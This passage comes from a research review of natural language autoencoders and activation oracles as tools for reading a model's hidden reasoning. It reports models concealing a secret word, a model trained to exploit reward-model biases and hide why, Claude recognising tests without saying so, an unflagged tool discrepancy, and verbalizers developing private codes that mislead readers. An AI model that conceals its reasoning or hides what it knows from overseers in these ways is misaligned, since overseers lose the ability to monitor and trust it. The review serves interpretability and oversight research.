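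Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits to the rabbit and reward descriptions changed what the model did, but they reply that this evidence came from the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the state in the reward experiment could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a particular output, since each would respond to the edit in the same way.

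I think they are right about the score, but the second point matters less for explaining a judgement. "Claude chose an even number because the prompt rewarded even numbers" can be true whichever of these the state is, as long as the reward caused that state. The experiments have a different weakness, which is that adding content about a penalty could change Claude's choice even if the original activation contained nothing about a reward, just as adding a sentence to the prompt could. A stricter test would remove the described content from the activation and check whether the original behaviour weakens.

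Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat a good reconstruction as proof that a description is accurate either. They warn that descriptions contain invented details, that the verbalizer might infer things the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given phrase. They recommend looking for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions, and checking conclusions by other methods. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. Anthropic's public announcement was less careful, presenting the method as one that "does speak for itself".

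Independent checks are hardest to find where the descriptions would be most useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude recognised it was being tested. Descriptions mentioned this recognition in more than 5 per cent of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 evaluations Claude never mentioned it in its own text. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern.

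The strongest check used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to do things it believed a reward model would score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. The verbalizer described such behaviour as a known bias of reward models, which is the reason the training had given the model for it. The verbalizer began as a copy of this model, so it might have drawn on its own knowledge of these biases instead of reading them from the activation. But a verbalizer trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases and not reward models, which suggests that the activation affected the descriptions.

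In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the method to models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference. For most of the models, the descriptions revealed the word.

### Descriptions with one false claim

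Several experiments have measured how much individual claims affect the reconstructor's error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims about the input text one at a time. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both effects were noisy. Šekrst and Geld argue that we would expect this ordering if claims reduced the error by being close to the topic, since true claims are usually the closest.

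*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports two tests of a released autoencoder. The first compared the description of an activation with descriptions of activations from other conversations. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor's estimate was closer to the activation when it was given the right description. The second test compared each description with a fluent alternative that differed in one false claim. The original description gave the closer estimate in only 60.2 per cent of these comparisons, about 1.5 standard errors above chance (standard error 6.7 points).

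Šekrst and Geld predict this pattern, though Denamganaï tested only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check against the transcript. Claims about what the model was doing remain untested. He also treated the verbalizer's description as the true one. These descriptions often contain errors, so some of his comparisons may have been between two false accounts.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions by a verbalizer for Qwen 2.5 7B. The reconstruction depended on only about 2 per cent of them. Dingeto treats this figure as a lower bound, because in a control a similar method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. He also found that much of the missing detail was probably not in the activation. A probe recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic. A reconstructor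 can't use an activation to check details the activation doesn't contain.

Dingeto found a more troubling failure in small networks trained on artificial stories and marketplace listings, where he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, so the reconstruction depended on false wording. For example, a verbalizer might consistently write "mirror" for an activation that had nothing to do with mirrors, and the reconstructor would learn what the word stood for. A separately trained reconstructor relied much less on the coded words.

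The larger autoencoders show little sign of private codes. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, and Denamganaï's rewriting test also found no private code. But private codes are a particular risk for the unnamed feature $u$. If conveying $u$ would improve the reconstruction but English has no word for it, training could lead the verbalizer to write "sarcastic" whenever $u$ is high, which would mislead readers of the description.

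### Informal tests of hidden reasoning and influence

Two studies posted online, neither a formal paper, tested whether released verbalizers describe how a model reached an answer. The first, *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, gave models about 900 competition maths problems and made them answer immediately. The researchers then read the verbalizer's description of the activation just before the answer. They concluded that the descriptions may sometimes show hidden reasoning, but not reliably.

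In one of the best examples, Gemma 3 27B had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. But the verbalizer might have recovered only the problem and the answer from the activation and made up the steps between them. Making up steps would be easier for a correct answer, since a wrong one needs a particular mistake to explain it. Of the descriptions for 763 wrong answers, only two pointed fairly clearly to a mistake.

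One of those problems was to find the smallest $n$ for which $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The description suggested that Gemma was looking for a Carmichael number, a kind of composite number that passes some tests for primes, and 561 is the smallest of these. When the researchers edited this mistake out of the description and steered the model as in the rabbit experiment, Gemma gave the right answer.

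The control weakens this evidence for the description. Across 65 problems with a plausible mistake to edit, steering with the matching edit corrected 11 answers, and steering with an edit from a different problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was often enough to change a wrong answer. Steering therefore tests a characterising clause only if unrelated edits of the same size have less effect. The reward experiment made such a comparison using a random vector, though an edit to an unrelated description would have been a closer match.

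The second study, Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, addresses nearly the same question as the hint tests. Sood designed the experiments and had an AI coding tool run them on two of the smaller released autoencoders. A model answered each question once normally and once with an influence, such as a claim that most people had chosen option C. Sood then tested whether a simple classifier could predict three things from the words in the autoencoders' descriptions.

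| What the classifier predicted, for survey questions | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | 0.98 or higher |
| The direction of the influence, where measurable | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Whether the influence changed the answer | 0.58 to 0.60 |

The answer alone predicted a change about as well as the full description did. But a probe trained on the same activations reached 0.86 for claims about what most people chose and 0.68 for a stated opinion from an invented person, so the activations contained relevant information that the descriptions left out. The probe might have detected weakly held answers, which are easy to change, rather than the influence itself. On another dataset, the descriptions did much better, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.92, but that dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, so the classifier may have relied on similarities between them.

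Sood also added a sentence to each description that said, truly or falsely, whether the user's opinion had influenced the model. The true sentence improved the reconstruction no more than the false one. If this holds generally, training does not reward a verbalizer for reporting what changed a judgement, even when ordinary words could describe it.

### Models trained to explain their own computations

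Reconstruction is not the only way to train an explainer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses experiments on a model to produce correct answers, and then trains a language model to give those answers in words. The explainer learns three tasks:

- **Describing features.** It receives a direction in the activations and has to say which inputs activate it. If the direction responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
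- **Predicting activation patching.** It has to say whether and how the output would change if researchers replaced part of the activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of".
- **Finding decisive input words.** It has to say whether and how the answer would change without certain words, such as "Hint: B".

In all three tasks, a copy of the target model generally explained it better than a different model did, even a more capable one. For the first task, the target was Llama 3.1 8B. The table scores each explainer out of 100 on how well its descriptions matched reference labels for features it had not seen in training, and on how well its descriptions of whole activations predicted their strength on other inputs.

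| Explainer | Match with reference labels | Prediction for whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The advantage could come from shared architecture rather than self-knowledge. Llama 3 8B explained the target's features equally well, despite being a different model. The larger Llama and Qwen models needed an extra component to convert the target's activations into a form they could use. When the researchers first trained this component to align the two models' activations, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score rose from 63.9 to 74.1. Explainers more similar to the target were also more accurate.

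A similar way of encoding information seems to explain the benefit better than a similar architecture does, since the larger Llama has much the same design as the target and did worst without the alignment. A close relative of the target can encode information similarly too, so the result gives little support to privileged access, in the sense of access that only the model itself has.

Copies of the target also have an advantage in predicting how an edited input would change its answer, because they can imitate how the target processes that input. Singh and colleagues make this point about an earlier experiment, in which Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Such a prediction shows that a model can simulate itself, but not that it represents facts about its own states.

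The explanations can still be faithful without privileged access. If people suspect the target model of hiding something, an explanation from a closely related model may be easier to trust.

The training answers limit what an explainer can say about a nameless feature. In the first task, the answers are short English labels, which predicted when a feature would be active with an average correlation of only 0.43, compared with 0.45 for the trained explainer's own descriptions. The training data might mislabel the moderation model's $u$ as "sarcastic tone", and the explainer would learn to repeat the mistake. The other two tasks don't require the explainer to name the feature. For example, it could correctly predict that replacing an activation with one from a harmless comment would remove the flag.

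### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about a model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on activations whose relevant content they know, for example because they specified it in a system prompt. A moderator could ask an oracle whether the hour of posting affected a label.

The question put to an oracle can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a reply concerning electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle asked whether a comment was sarcastic might likewise say yes because the question made that plausible. An NLA is given no question that could suggest an answer, but its output may omit what the moderator wants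 to know. In the maths study, an oracle for Qwen3 was less noisy than the NLAs, but it sometimes produced a coherent solution to a different problem.

### The variance that the text leaves out

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained. Short descriptions and imperfect training would leave some variance unexplained even if language could express the whole activation, so this figure does not measure the share that language cannot express.

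Imperfect training almost certainly accounts for some of these systems' errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the fraction of variance explained (FVE) kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Gemma 3 27B, it went from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of reinforcement learning. In the maths study, the Qwen 2.5 autoencoder did worse than guessing the average activation on 29 of the 39 easier problems that Qwen solved. Much of the error lay in a single direction shared across problems, and correcting for it made most reconstructions better than the average. That error came from a consistent bias in the reconstructor, not from missing words. Dingeto's small networks also left out facts for which they had words. In the marketplace listings, probes could recover some facts 55 to 72 per cent of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only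 15 to 26 per cent of the time.

The FVE also fell substantially when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues condensed descriptions to two or three sentences. Even a 500-token description can't specify an activation exactly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can carry at most about 8,300 bits, and readable English carries far fewer, while an activation with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Some variance could therefore remain unexplained even if every feature had a name.

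Some of the unexplained variance may come from features that can't be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable", such as when a model can't state the trigger for a hidden behaviour even though other methods can detect it. Their results don't show how common this is. The FVE doesn't give an upper limit either, because the text could convey such a feature in a private code, which would raise the score without telling a reader anything.

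A feature's share of the variance is also a poor measure of how much it matters for a judgement. $u$ could account for 1 per cent of the variance and still determine most flags, and an autoencoder with an FVE of 0.95 could leave it out completely. Similarly, the J-space holds a small part of each activation but has a large effect on what Claude can report.

A better test would be to put the reconstruction back into the model and check whether the judgement changes. Suppose the description of a comment omits $u$, so the reconstructor uses an average value of 0.5. A comment with an insult and a $u$ of 0.9 would still be flagged, because its score would fall only from 0.92 to 0.60. But without the insult, the score would fall from 0.72 to 0.40 and the comment would no longer be flagged. That change would show that the description had left out something the judgement depended on.

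Researchers could then allow longer descriptions, train for longer and repeat the test. If the flag came back and the new text mentioned, for example, the hour of posting, then the missing feature could be put into words. If the flag never came back, and a probe could still find the cause in the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$, that would be better evidence of a feature the verbalizer can't put into words. It still wouldn't show that people lack the concept, since the verbalizer might not have learned to express it.
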